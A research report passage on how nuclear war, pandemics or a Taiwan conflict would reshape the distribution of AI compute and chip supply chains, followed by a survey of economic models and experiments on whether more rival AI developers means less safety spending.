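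Partial damage could have the opposite effect. Leonard describes an exercise in which European officials considered what would happen if Taiwan's chip exports fell by half. They thought their economies would manage until the participants playing Taiwan and the United States told them that all the remaining chips would go to the Americans, because Taiwan depends on American military support. A war that left Taiwan independent and some of its plants working could therefore strengthen the United States relative to China and everyone else. China might gain less than it hoped from capturing the plants intact, since they need foreign machines, parts and software to keep working.

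Both governments know how much they could lose. *China to face huge economic costs if Taiwan Strait is blocked* (IANS, 2026) reports a Washington think tank's warning that a blockade would damage China's trade. In *The Chain of Peace*, Pham and Scholten (2026) ask whether shared dependence on companies such as ASML might deter a war. If it does, the deterrent will weaken as each side builds its own supply chain.

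### Which outcome each catastrophe favors

The table combines these estimates with the earlier evidence on war and trade. The last column is a judgment, since none of the models was built to predict who would lead in AI.

| Catastrophe | Likely distribution of damage | Effect on trade | Outcome it favors, and why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war between the United States and China | Both badly damaged, along with many allies; heavy soot would also harm bystanders | Near collapse at first, and little US-China trade for years afterwards | Fragmented, with every bloc poorer, because neither leader escapes and the survivors have few ways to trade |
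| Nuclear war that one AI power stays out of | Very uneven if there is little soot, much less so if there is a lot | The combatants drop out; food exports may stop | Unipolar if there is little soot and the bystander can make or already has enough chips; otherwise unclear |
| Nuclear war between India and Pakistan | Data centers intact; northern harvests fall if there is enough soot | Large losses in food trade, smaller ones in technology | Symmetric damage, because the leading AI powers all keep their industry |
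| Severe pandemic | Many deaths everywhere, but little physical damage | Borders close quickly and probably reopen | Symmetric damage, because the leading powers lose similar shares of their workers |
| Pandemic with unequal vaccines or power failures | One power keeps working while others stop | Longer closures and export bans | Unipolar, if the power that keeps working already has a strong AI industry |
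| War over Taiwan that destroys its chip plants | The United States and China both lose output and new chips | US-China trade mostly stops; trade with neutral countries falls less | Fragmented, because two damaged rivals survive and each builds its own supply chain |
| War over Taiwan that leaves some plants working | Whichever side gets the remaining chips loses less | US-China trade mostly stops | Still fragmented at first, but with a better chance of a unipolar outcome later |

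## Whether one country or bloc could build advanced AI alone

No country makes the best AI chips by itself, since the supply chain runs through the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea. China is the only country with companies working at nearly every step, but its best chip does arithmetic about half as fast as one Nvidia began selling in 2022. If a catastrophe cut these places off from one another, each would have only the chips it already had and any it could make itself.

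### Compute by country

In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated that about 72 percent of the world's new AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States, about 10 percent in China (including the chips China makes itself), and the remaining 18 percent elsewhere. The shares are based on customs records of shipments between countries and estimates of domestic production.

Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysian customs recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

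Epoch AI's *AI supercomputers performance share by country* used an older method, listing data centers one by one, and put the United States at about three quarters of total performance in May 2025 and China at 15 percent. That list covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's computing clusters by performance, according to *US vs China*, a website that compares the two countries' AI industries. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because they include only verified systems. China's lower share in the newer estimate may therefore come from the change of method. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China at about 11 percent, measured by the electricity its chips can draw.

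Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world's total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. Based on that total, the United States would have about 12.3 million and China about 1.7 million, which is close to the roughly two million that Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies for China.

A chip's owner and users may be in a different country from the chip itself. Five American companies own 71 percent of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, and some of it is abroad. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that customers can use a distant data center through the cloud. After a catastrophe, the chip's location would probably matter most, because a government could seize a foreign company's data center and a broken cable could cut off foreign customers.

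Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, draw a similar distinction between the supply chain positions a country's companies hold and those located in the country. They link Swiss companies to nine positions in the AI supply chain, but production and operations in Switzerland account for only one. Vietnamese firms hold one position, while Vietnam hosts four, including chip assembly and testing. If trade stopped, Vietnam might get more use from its foreign-owned factories than Switzerland would from its head offices, provided the factories could run without foreign parts.

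### The supply chain, step by step

The table gives a rough judgment of what each country or bloc could do if its foreign trade stopped but its own plants, workers and power supply survived. The allies are Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and Europe.

| Step | United States alone | United States with allies | China alone | Europe alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | The world's best | The world's best | Capable, but about four years behind | Skilled engineers, but no large maker of AI training chips |
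| Lithography (chip-printing) machines | Important parts, but no complete advanced machine | The world's only advanced machines | Older kinds, with a long way to catch up | Most of an advanced machine, but not its light source |
| Fabrication | Several advanced plants that need foreign parts and materials | The world's best, mostly in Taiwan | Chips about two generations old, at high cost | Mostly older chips |
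| Memory | One large firm, with most of its production in Asia | Nearly all of the world's supply | A small but growing supply, two generations behind | Almost none |
| Packaging | Some, and growing | The world's best, mostly in Taiwan | A large industry, less advanced | Very little |
| Power equipment | Makes turbines but imports most large transformers | Enough, with long waits | The world's largest producer | A strong producer |

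**Design.** American companies lead in chip design and in chip-design software. Huawei, Cambricon and Alibaba design AI chips in China. Design should survive a catastrophe better than the other steps, because it mainly needs engineers, computers and stored files.

The software that runs on the finished chips is harder to replace. AI developers have spent years finding faults in CUDA, Nvidia's software, and Nvidia has fixed them. Huawei's equivalent is much less mature. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers. It went back to Nvidia, according to Epoch AI.

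ASML's most advanced lithography machines print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. ASML assembles them in the Netherlands, with mirrors from Germany and a light source from its subsidiary in San Diego, so neither Europe nor the United States could build one alone. Plants that already own the machines could keep using them until they needed ASML's parts or engineers.

Export controls stop China from buying these machines, and Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese firms to produce their own until after 2030. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, uses older machines and prints each layer in several passes to get finer lines. This is slower and more expensive. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, about half as many as the process TSMC uses to make Nvidia's newest chips.

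Taiwan makes more than 90 percent of the most advanced chips, according to Observer Research Foundation's *The Global Microchip Conflict*. TSMC and Intel have advanced plants in the United States, but these plants are far from replacing Taiwan's production. *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race* lists problems with training, permits and supplies at TSMC's Arizona site. In Taiwan, more than 300 companies cover every stage from chip design to testing, according to Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*.

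Even the American plants depend partly on China. *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that more than 5 percent of the equipment and materials American chipmakers buy comes from China, and that China has about 90 percent of the rare earths they need. Even a 5 percent share matters, because a plant can stop for lack of a single chemical. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Chained to China* (2025) also warns of growing reliance on China for older, simpler chips, which most electronic devices need. Those devices would include the power supplies and cooling systems of a data center full of Nvidia processors. The American Enterprise Institute's *No Gas, No Chips* (2026) calls American self-sufficiency in chips unrealistic and recommends mineral reserves and backup suppliers that chipmakers approve in advance.

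Each AI processor sits beside stacks of fast memory chips called high-bandwidth memory (HBM). SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, make most of it. Micron is American but makes most of its memory in Taiwan and Japan. The United States could therefore have working processor plants and still lack the memory to finish its AI chips. China's main producer, CXMT, has only recently begun making HBM in quantity.

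TechSpot describes an AI chip that TSMC made in Arizona but had to ship to Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins it to its memory. Intel packages advanced chips in New Mexico, and other American packaging plants are on the way. China already assembles and tests older chips on a large scale. Huawei is relying on packaging for most of its near-term progress, putting more silicon into each package to make up for less dense circuits.

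**Power equipment.** A data center needs transformers to lower the voltage of electricity from long-distance lines. The United States imports most of its large transformers, and buyers often wait two years or more. China has ample electricity and makes more transformers than any other country. After a nuclear war, though, hospitals and water pumps would need new transformers at least as urgently as data centers.

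The United States depends on its allies at most steps, but it doesn't need every one of them. Samsung makes advanced processors as well as memory, and it can package them together. If Taiwan's plants were gone but South Korea and the Netherlands survived, the allied group would still have a supplier at every step, though with far less capacity. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) similarly concludes that, in peacetime, only a coalition can match the scale of China's factories and protected home market.

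China would be better placed than the United States to make an AI chip without foreign trade, but the chip would be much worse. China's economy may also suffer more than the US economy from a chip shortage. Epoch AI traced chips through tables of what each industry buys from the others and estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed to a chip supply disruption as the United States. That figure covers everything that contains a chip, including cars and phones, so a government willing to save its remaining chips for AI could limit the effect on its AI program.

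### What China achieves while partly cut off

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million of them in 2026, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much more powerful, so Huawei's output in H100-equivalents would be 880,000 against Nvidia's 23 million, or less than 4 percent as much. Other countries can't count on getting any of Huawei's chips, because Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reported in September that Huawei had postponed selling them worldwide.

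Even 880,000 is more than China could make alone. Chinese firms bought over 10 million foreign stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before American controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026. Of this year's 1.5 million Huawei chips, only about 240,000 use Chinese HBM, and another 750,000 use slower memory that Chinese firms can supply. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output would stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

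Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied one of the largest AI data centers in China. They counted the cooling units visible in satellite images, estimated how much heat the units could remove, and used that to infer how much electricity and how many chips the data center could run. They estimated that it has the computing power of 81,000 H100 chips, with a 90 percent chance that the true figure is between 36,000 and 141,000. The world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about fourteen times as much computing power.

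Most of the chips at the Horinger data center are Huawei's Ascend 910C. Technicians who took one apart found processors made by TSMC and memory from South Korea. So even a data center full of Huawei's chips is not evidence of what China could build without imports.

China is much closer to the United States in AI models than in chips. *US vs China*, citing Stanford's index, puts the gap between the two countries' best models at 2.7 percentage points in March 2026, down from at least 17.5 in early 2023. In 2025, private investment in AI was 23 times higher in the United States than in China. Several leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so outsiders can run them and check how good they are.

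Some of this success comes from skill in working with less hardware, but Chinese developers have also had plenty of foreign help. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* found that DeepSeek, one of the best-known Chinese developers, still answered most of its users' requests on Western chips. Chinese researchers can also read American papers and query American models.

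A developer a few months behind can also skip many of the leader's failed experiments. An isolated bloc would lose this help and its foreign chips at the same time. The small gap between Chinese and American models is therefore good evidence that a follower can keep up while the two countries are connected, but weaker evidence that it could keep up if they were cut off from each other.

### Why export controls are a mild test

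American controls on advanced chips are the closest thing today to a deliberate experiment in cutting off an AI power. They have clearly slowed China's production of these chips, but Chinese companies still use them.

Grunewald describes Megaspeed, a Singapore company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025 and rented computing power to Alibaba and other Chinese firms. Such rentals are generally legal if neither the chips' owner nor its parent company is headquartered in China. American officials suspect that some of the chips were smuggled into China, which Megaspeed denies.

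The export rules keep changing. According to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, the Trump administration announced in December 2025 that it would let Nvidia sell China its H200, the most powerful AI chip it had yet approved for sale there. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have since entered mainland China. *Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that another 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had not approved large-scale imports. The present separation is therefore partly China's own choice. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, 2026, Rhodium Group says the American government can either bargain over the controls or enforce them firmly, and expects something in between.

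US export controls have probably also given China a reason to replace its suppliers. *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* (Hale, 2026) reports on a study that found Chinese companies had benefited from the controls. A protected market gives Huawei customers who might otherwise have bought from Nvidia. But four years after the controls began, Huawei still can't make enough chips for those customers, so any benefit has been slow to increase China's compute. A bloc that had to replace its suppliers after a catastrophe might need even longer.

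A catastrophe that closed the borders would be much harsher in several ways:

- China still has machines from ASML and foreign materials. Without them, SMIC's output might fall below even today's level.
- Chinese companies had more than two years' warning that the limits on memory might tighten, which gave them time to build a stockpile. A nuclear war might give no warning.
- The controls cover a narrow set of goods. China goes on selling cars and electronics to the world and can use the income to pay for its chip industry.
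- The United States has kept its own suppliers throughout, so the controls are no guide to how it would manage without Taiwan or ASML.

The United States faced a small version of the last problem when China cut off supplies of rare earths and magnets in response to American controls. SemiAnalysis reports that Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said Nvidia had to resume some sales to China to restart the shipments.

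China now also proposes to limit exports of AI technology. On October 16, 2026, two ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies to its export control list, 23 of them in AI. The draft would ban exports of core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data, and from AI agents that serve defense, core government work or important information networks, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The draft also covers methods for designing AI chips with stacked or closely joined parts, the approach Huawei is counting on to catch up.

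The proposal would still let some AI technology and services reach foreign users. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that the draft distinguishes transferring a technology from letting foreigners use it as a service, and that it exempts some services. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that technology already public through open-source releases would also be exempt. The commerce ministry says the revision is routine and not aimed at any particular country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026).

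Still, companies have had to register some transfers in advance since the day the draft appeared. Both leading AI powers now have officials and lists for deciding which AI technology may leave the country. In an emergency, either government could add to its list within days, much as governments did with masks in 2020.

### The effective number of AI powers

Economists often turn a set of market shares into an effective number of competitors, and the same formula works for compute:

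N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

Each s is one power's fractional share of the world's compute. N is 4 if four powers have a quarter each, and 1 if one power has everything. The sum in the denominator is the measure of concentration that Akimitsu applied to the chip supply chain, on a different scale. Akimitsu's score of 8,100 for advanced packaging corresponds to about 1.2 equal suppliers.

Suppose the United States has 75 percent of the world's compute, China 15, Europe 5 and everyone else 5. The squares of these shares add up to 0.59, so N, the reciprocal of that sum, is about 1.7. If the damage is symmetric, with all four losing 90 percent of their chips, their shares stay the same, and so does N.

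Suppose the United States loses 90 percent, China loses half and the others lose nothing. They are left with 7.5, 7.5, 5 and 5, or 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent of the new total. The squares of these shares add up to 0.26, so N rises to about 3.8. If instead the United States loses nothing and the others each lose 90 percent, N falls to about 1.1.

The table repeats the calculation with current shares. Epoch AI estimates the United States' share at 72 percent and China's at 10 percent. Europe's 5 percent is Europe 2031's projection for 2031, and everyone else has the remaining 13 percent.

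| Damage | N with shares of 75, 15, 5 and 5 | N with shares of 72, 10, 5 and 13 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| All lose 90% | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| United States loses 90%, China 50%, others nothing | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| United States spared, the rest lose 90% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| China spared, the rest lose 90% | 2.0 | 2.3 |

The last row matters for the argument that China could become the sole hegemon by staying out of a nuclear war. A tenth of the United States' chips would nearly equal three quarters of China's present stock. Starting from current shares, the United States would have to lose about 97 percent of its compute, and the others 90 percent, before China had as large a share as the United States has today. A years-long failure of the American power grid could cause losses that large, but destroying some of the data centers would not.

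The result also depends on who counts as a separate power. "Everyone else" includes countries as different as Japan, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, which are unlikely to pool their chips. If "everyone else" were counted as five equal powers, N in the third row would be 6.7 instead of 3.4.

N leaves out at least three things that could decide who leads: skill, electricity and the ability to make new chips. Skill matters because DeepSeek had enough Huawei chips to attempt a training run and still couldn't finish it. Chips are also useless without electricity, and the four AI buildings at Horinger could supply their computers with up to 286 megawatts, about the output of a small power station. The ability to make new chips would matter more with each year that passed.

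### Surviving chips and new ones

If a tenth of today's chips survived a catastrophe, they would be enough for several separate AI programs. Based on Stanford's total, the United States would have about 1.2 million H100-equivalents left, roughly as many as Colossus 2 has. China would have about 170,000, enough for two data centers the size of Horinger, and Europe would have about 85,000, enough for one. DeepSeek used about 2,000 Nvidia chips to train its V3 model, which rivaled the best American models of late 2024 on many tests.

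These programs would probably not reach today's frontier quickly, since the chips would be scattered and many would be in use for other work. But governments could reassign those chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* points out that the leading developers don't have a large part of the world's AI compute. Old model weights would also survive in many places, so each bloc could start from a capable model. So in the first few years after a catastrophe, several AI powers seem more likely than one, unless the damage is very uneven.

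New chips would gradually matter more than old ones, a shift that happens very quickly in peacetime. Emberson found in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, about 70 percent of the world's AI compute is less than a year old. Nvidia's expected output for 2026 alone exceeds Stanford's figure for the world total.

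After a catastrophe, the first bloc to restart production would have no such pace to keep up with. Suppose the four powers have 7.5, 7.5, 5 and 5 units of compute, and only one of the larger two can make new chips, at 3 units a year. N would fall from 3.8 to 2.6 after five years and to 2.0 after ten. If the old chips had worn out by then, the only producer would have nearly all the working compute. A fragmented outcome could become unipolar in this way without another war.

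It isn't obvious which bloc could build advanced AI alone after a catastrophe. Using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei is projected to produce around 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028. That is about 1 percent of Nvidia's expected output, but it would nearly match the American stock left after a 90 percent loss. If Taiwan's plants were gone and China's were intact, China's chip industry, though weak now, could become the world's strongest. This assumes that SMIC could keep its foreign machines running, which nobody outside the company can judge well.

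The allied countries would have better technology than China, but their supply chain could fail in more places. If ASML, Samsung and the American plants all survived and ships could move between them, the allies could probably overtake China again within several years. If any one of the three was lost, the others would have to make do with the machines and memory they had. RAND's *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* describes an exercise in which American officials and companies looked for responses to the loss of Taiwan's chips. They found no good short-term options, and RAND concluded that the advantage goes to whichever countries can best withstand the disruption. How well the United States could withstand it would depend more on whether it could still trade with South Korea and the Netherlands than on how many chips it had left.

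## Models and experiments on how the number of rivals affects safety

The number of AI programs that survived a catastrophe could also affect how much each spent on safety. Economists and philosophers have built models of how rivals trade safety for speed, and a few researchers have studied that choice in experiments with people and language models. Most of the models of rivalry are about companies, and none includes a nuclear war or a pandemic, so applying them to the world after a catastrophe is an inference.

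### Cutting safety to get ahead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) introduced the model that much of the later work refers to. In it, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and µ, and then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

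A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that a disaster is worth 0 to every team. The model therefore describes a common hazard, one that harms all teams equally.

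Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake the leader, the follower would have to set its safety Δ lower than the leader's safety level, s. Winning that way would be worth s − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win would be worth s(1 − e). The two are equal when s = Δ/e, so the leader can be that safe without tempting the follower to overtake it.

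If the capabilities are 0.9 and 0.6, the lead is 0.3. With the maximum enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70 percent. With an enmity of 0.5, the safety level is 0.6 and the risk is 40 percent. At that enmity, a lead of 0.5 would be enough for complete safety.

This is the simplest form of the argument that a developer with a large lead can use it to take more precautions. With maximum enmity, the leader is completely safe only if its lead is at least 1, the most the follower could gain by dropping every precaution.

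Armstrong and colleagues then averaged over all the capabilities that n teams might have. If everyone knows everyone's capability and µ is no greater than e, the result is:

Disaster risk = 1 − µ / (e(n + 1))

If each team knows only its own capability, and µ is less than en − e + 1, it is:

Disaster risk = 1 − µn / ((n + 1)(en − e + 1))

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the risk is 1 − µ/(en), and it is zero once µ reaches en. A high µ means that skill matters much more than risk-taking. The table gives the risk for an enmity of 0.5, using these formulas and the matching ones for larger values of µ.

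| What the teams know | Two teams, µ = 1 | Five teams, µ = 1 | Two teams, µ = 5 | Five teams, µ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

More teams usually mean more risk, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take safety risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

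The teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's progress. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut its precautions, while a team that doesn't know where its rivals are chooses precautions suited to an average race. This result depends on each team choosing only once. If teams could watch each other and respond, they might use the same information to slow down together.

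### How more labs speed up the race

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models how fast competing labs would develop AI between the point when it can automate machine learning engineering and the point when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its compute among serving customers, safety research and research on stronger models. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a slower lab usually reaches each dangerous stage with more of this knowledge. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out what all of them stand to gain. The labs also compete for a commercial prize, and a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a given rival by 2.5.

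A lab will accept another month of delay only if the delay reduces the total hazard by enough. For N labs, the required reduction is:

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here r is the monthly discount rate (how much less a lab values a gain that comes a month later), κ is how strongly an early arrival improves the odds of the prize, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. With three labs, Gan sets these at 0.25 percent, 0.075 and 0.5, which gives about 8.3 percent. Under a common rule that set the same pace for every lab, a reduction of only 0.25 percent would justify a month's delay, because the harm to all the labs would count and moving the prize from one lab to another would bring no overall gain.

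| Arrangement | Compute spent on stronger models | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Three labs, no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The 18 months and 75 percent for three racing labs are inputs. Gan took them from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that the model would reproduce them. The useful result is how much the other rows differ from the row for three racing labs. If the starting probability is 25 percent instead of 75, a common rule still cuts it to about 4 percent, but the race adds 21 percentage points of risk instead of 69.

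Slowing one lab reduces the risk of catastrophe much less than a rule that slows every lab. If a single lab slows to the pace set by the common rule, its two rivals cut their research only from 50 to 35 percent of their compute, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. Making every lab spend five times as much on safety reduces the risk about as little, because the labs respond by racing faster.

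Full sharing of findings would work much better. If every lab published each discovery at once, none could get ahead, and each would bear all the danger its own research added. The labs would then slow to the same pace as under a common rule. Gan notes that real labs publish late, keep some work private and have foreign rivals who read what they publish.

In Gan's model, each extra lab brings its own compute. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead models firms that share a fixed pool of resources. This is closer to a catastrophe that splits the world into blocs, since the split would not create new chips. Each firm divides its share between speed and safety, and as the number of firms rises, more of the pool goes to speed.

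Once there are more than a certain number of firms, the firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety, new study finds* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm even if it had stayed out of the race, so it might as well try to win.

Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. If there are few firms, it also makes AGI safer, because they can do more safety work, but if there are many, it makes AGI more dangerous. By the same logic, a war that left the surviving AI powers poor would delay AGI, but might make it more dangerous if there were two of them and safer if there were many.

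### When two rivals race and when they slow down

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time and respond to each other. A safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, rises at a steady rate g, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

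A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β as its rival's capability grows. The outcome depends on how dangerous it is to race from the threshold, which Fudenberg and Koh summarize as a single rate, the effective hazard:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race. Neither will stay at the threshold, because racing pays better whatever the other does.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, they may either race or pace themselves, meaning that they advance only as fast as safety does. Both would usually prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about alone.
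- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and constant racing is not. A leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did.

If α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, the two limits are 0.5 and 1. In one example with an effective hazard of 0.9, a leader at the threshold can either race or wait for a rival slightly behind it. If the rival will also slow down once it catches up, waiting gives the leader a higher payoff. If the rival will race forever, the leader's payoff is 0.3396 from waiting and 0.3448 from racing, so it races even though the difference is under 2 percent.

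In this model, a leader far above the threshold never waits, because safety would take too long to catch up. The argument that a leader can use its lead for safety therefore holds only if the leader slows down while its AI is still close to what researchers know how to control.

Hidden capabilities make pacing harder. If each firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay, one firm can secretly speed up and build a lead before the other notices, and it keeps that lead even if the other starts racing. When the danger is low, the firms don't pace, whatever the delay. When it is moderate, they can pace only if the delay is short enough, and when it is high, they can pace however long the delay is.

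*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* models two states that each choose once between racing and pausing. Racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Pausing removes a state's own contribution to the risk but puts the state at a disadvantage in the race, although a state that is far enough ahead can pause and still win. The result depends on the gap between the states, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of AI, and how uncertain the technology is.

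Two nearly equal rivals race unless both fear losing control of AI enough to pause. When one rival is clearly ahead, it may pause because it expects to win anyway, while the follower races because it sees no other chance to win. The leader's caution then doesn't make the world safe, since the follower might succeed. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) proposes modeling the contest between the United States and China as a series of interactions instead of a single decision, an approach borrowed from the early study of nuclear strategy.

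*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) presents a much more pessimistic result. Tan argues that a bigger catastrophe would not deter either side if both would suffer it equally. A state deciding whether to wait compares winning with losing. If the catastrophe is just as likely and just as bad either way, it cancels out of the comparison, leaving only the prize. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of conditions in which states go ahead despite expecting a net loss.

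The disagreement is mostly about whether waiting makes anyone safer. In Tan's model, the rival is already racing and will deploy its AI regardless, so a state that waits gives up the prize without becoming safer. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a state that pauses can lower the risk. Tan's argument also depends on second place being worth almost nothing. *Against racing to AGI* argues that a decisive advantage is less likely than people often assume, and finds that once the expected prize shrinks, racing is no longer the best response to everything the other side might do.

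Tan accepts that restraint may be possible before a race has begun, as Abraham, Kavner and Moon found with an earlier model. A catastrophe that stopped AI development in both countries for years might return them to that point. They would then have to decide again whether to start, and an agreement not to start is easier to negotiate than an agreement to stop when a rival is months from success.

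### Experiments and war games

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people compete in a simplified AI race. They recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 finished. In each round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and also earned them more immediately. From the fifth round onward, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize worth £2.

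Unsafe choices raised a player's own risk of losing everything after winning. A winner who had always chosen unsafe development faced a 10, 60 or 90 percent chance of this, depending on the group, and one who had chosen it half the time faced half that chance. The loser kept the money from each round and faced no risk.

The researchers found no difference in how safely people behaved when the maximum risk was 60 percent and when it was 90 percent, although before collecting data they had predicted safer behavior at 90. A player's general attitude to risk, which the researchers measured with a choice of gambles, did not predict unsafe choices either. The 10 percent group, which they added later, chose unsafe development somewhat more often than the other two.

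The clearest pattern was that players imitated their opponents. Among players who had just chosen safely, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 80 percent higher if the opponent had just made one. The evidence on falling behind, which gave the study its title, is weaker. When both players had just chosen safely, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 26 percent lower for each step a player was ahead. But this pattern reversed after a player had made an unsafe choice, and in a simpler analysis that did not let the effect of a lead vary with previous choices, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose unsafe development. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed.

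The rules also gave players who expected to lose little reason to be careful, since only winners could suffer a setback. *To regulate or not* (2019), an earlier model from the same line of research, likewise puts the risk only on the players who take it. If the hazard were shared, a reckless follower could ruin the careful leader too. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people copy a rival's risk-taking than that a trailing country would risk everyone's survival.

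Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues ran the same race with language models as players in *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026). In the first five rounds of two-player races, humans chose unsafe development 56 percent of the time. The rates for the seven AI models ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

Two of the models also played in groups of three, four and five. GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 percent. Neither model's rate rose steadily with group size. Pham and colleagues warn against treating these results as the effect of group size, because adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions.

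In the simulated race, GPT-5-nano made unsafe choices more often when it was last (33 percent) than when it was leading (20 percent), but the pattern reversed when the instructions described a company executive who liked risk. The instructions affected choices far more than a player's position. In a separate test, another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time, so such models may not follow the game. These races therefore reveal little about what governments would do, although they suggest that a state relying on AI advice could get very different recommendations from different models.

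War games let players negotiate, bluff and change their minds. In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about AI competition, teams act as governments and technology companies over several years of imagined progress. People who have run dozens of sessions report that races tend to be destabilizing, and that players often reach international agreements but struggle to keep them. These are their impressions, not a controlled comparison of games with few and many rivals. No published AI war game appears to begin after a nuclear war or a severe pandemic.

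### One hegemon, two equal blocs or several hidden ones

If a catastrophe left one AI power with its rivals many years behind, its lead in Armstrong's model would probably be larger than anything the others could gain by abandoning safety, so it could take every precaution. In Gan's model, with a single lab in the formula, the benefit required from a month's delay falls to 0.25 percent, the same as under a common rule.

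But one country can contain several racing labs. Gan's three labs are all in the same country, and they would keep racing if every foreign competitor disappeared. If the United States alone came through a war with its AI industry intact, its companies would still compete for the same customers and investors. To stop the race, the government would have to merge them or set a common pace. It could do that more easily than now, because companies could no longer object that slowing down would let China win.

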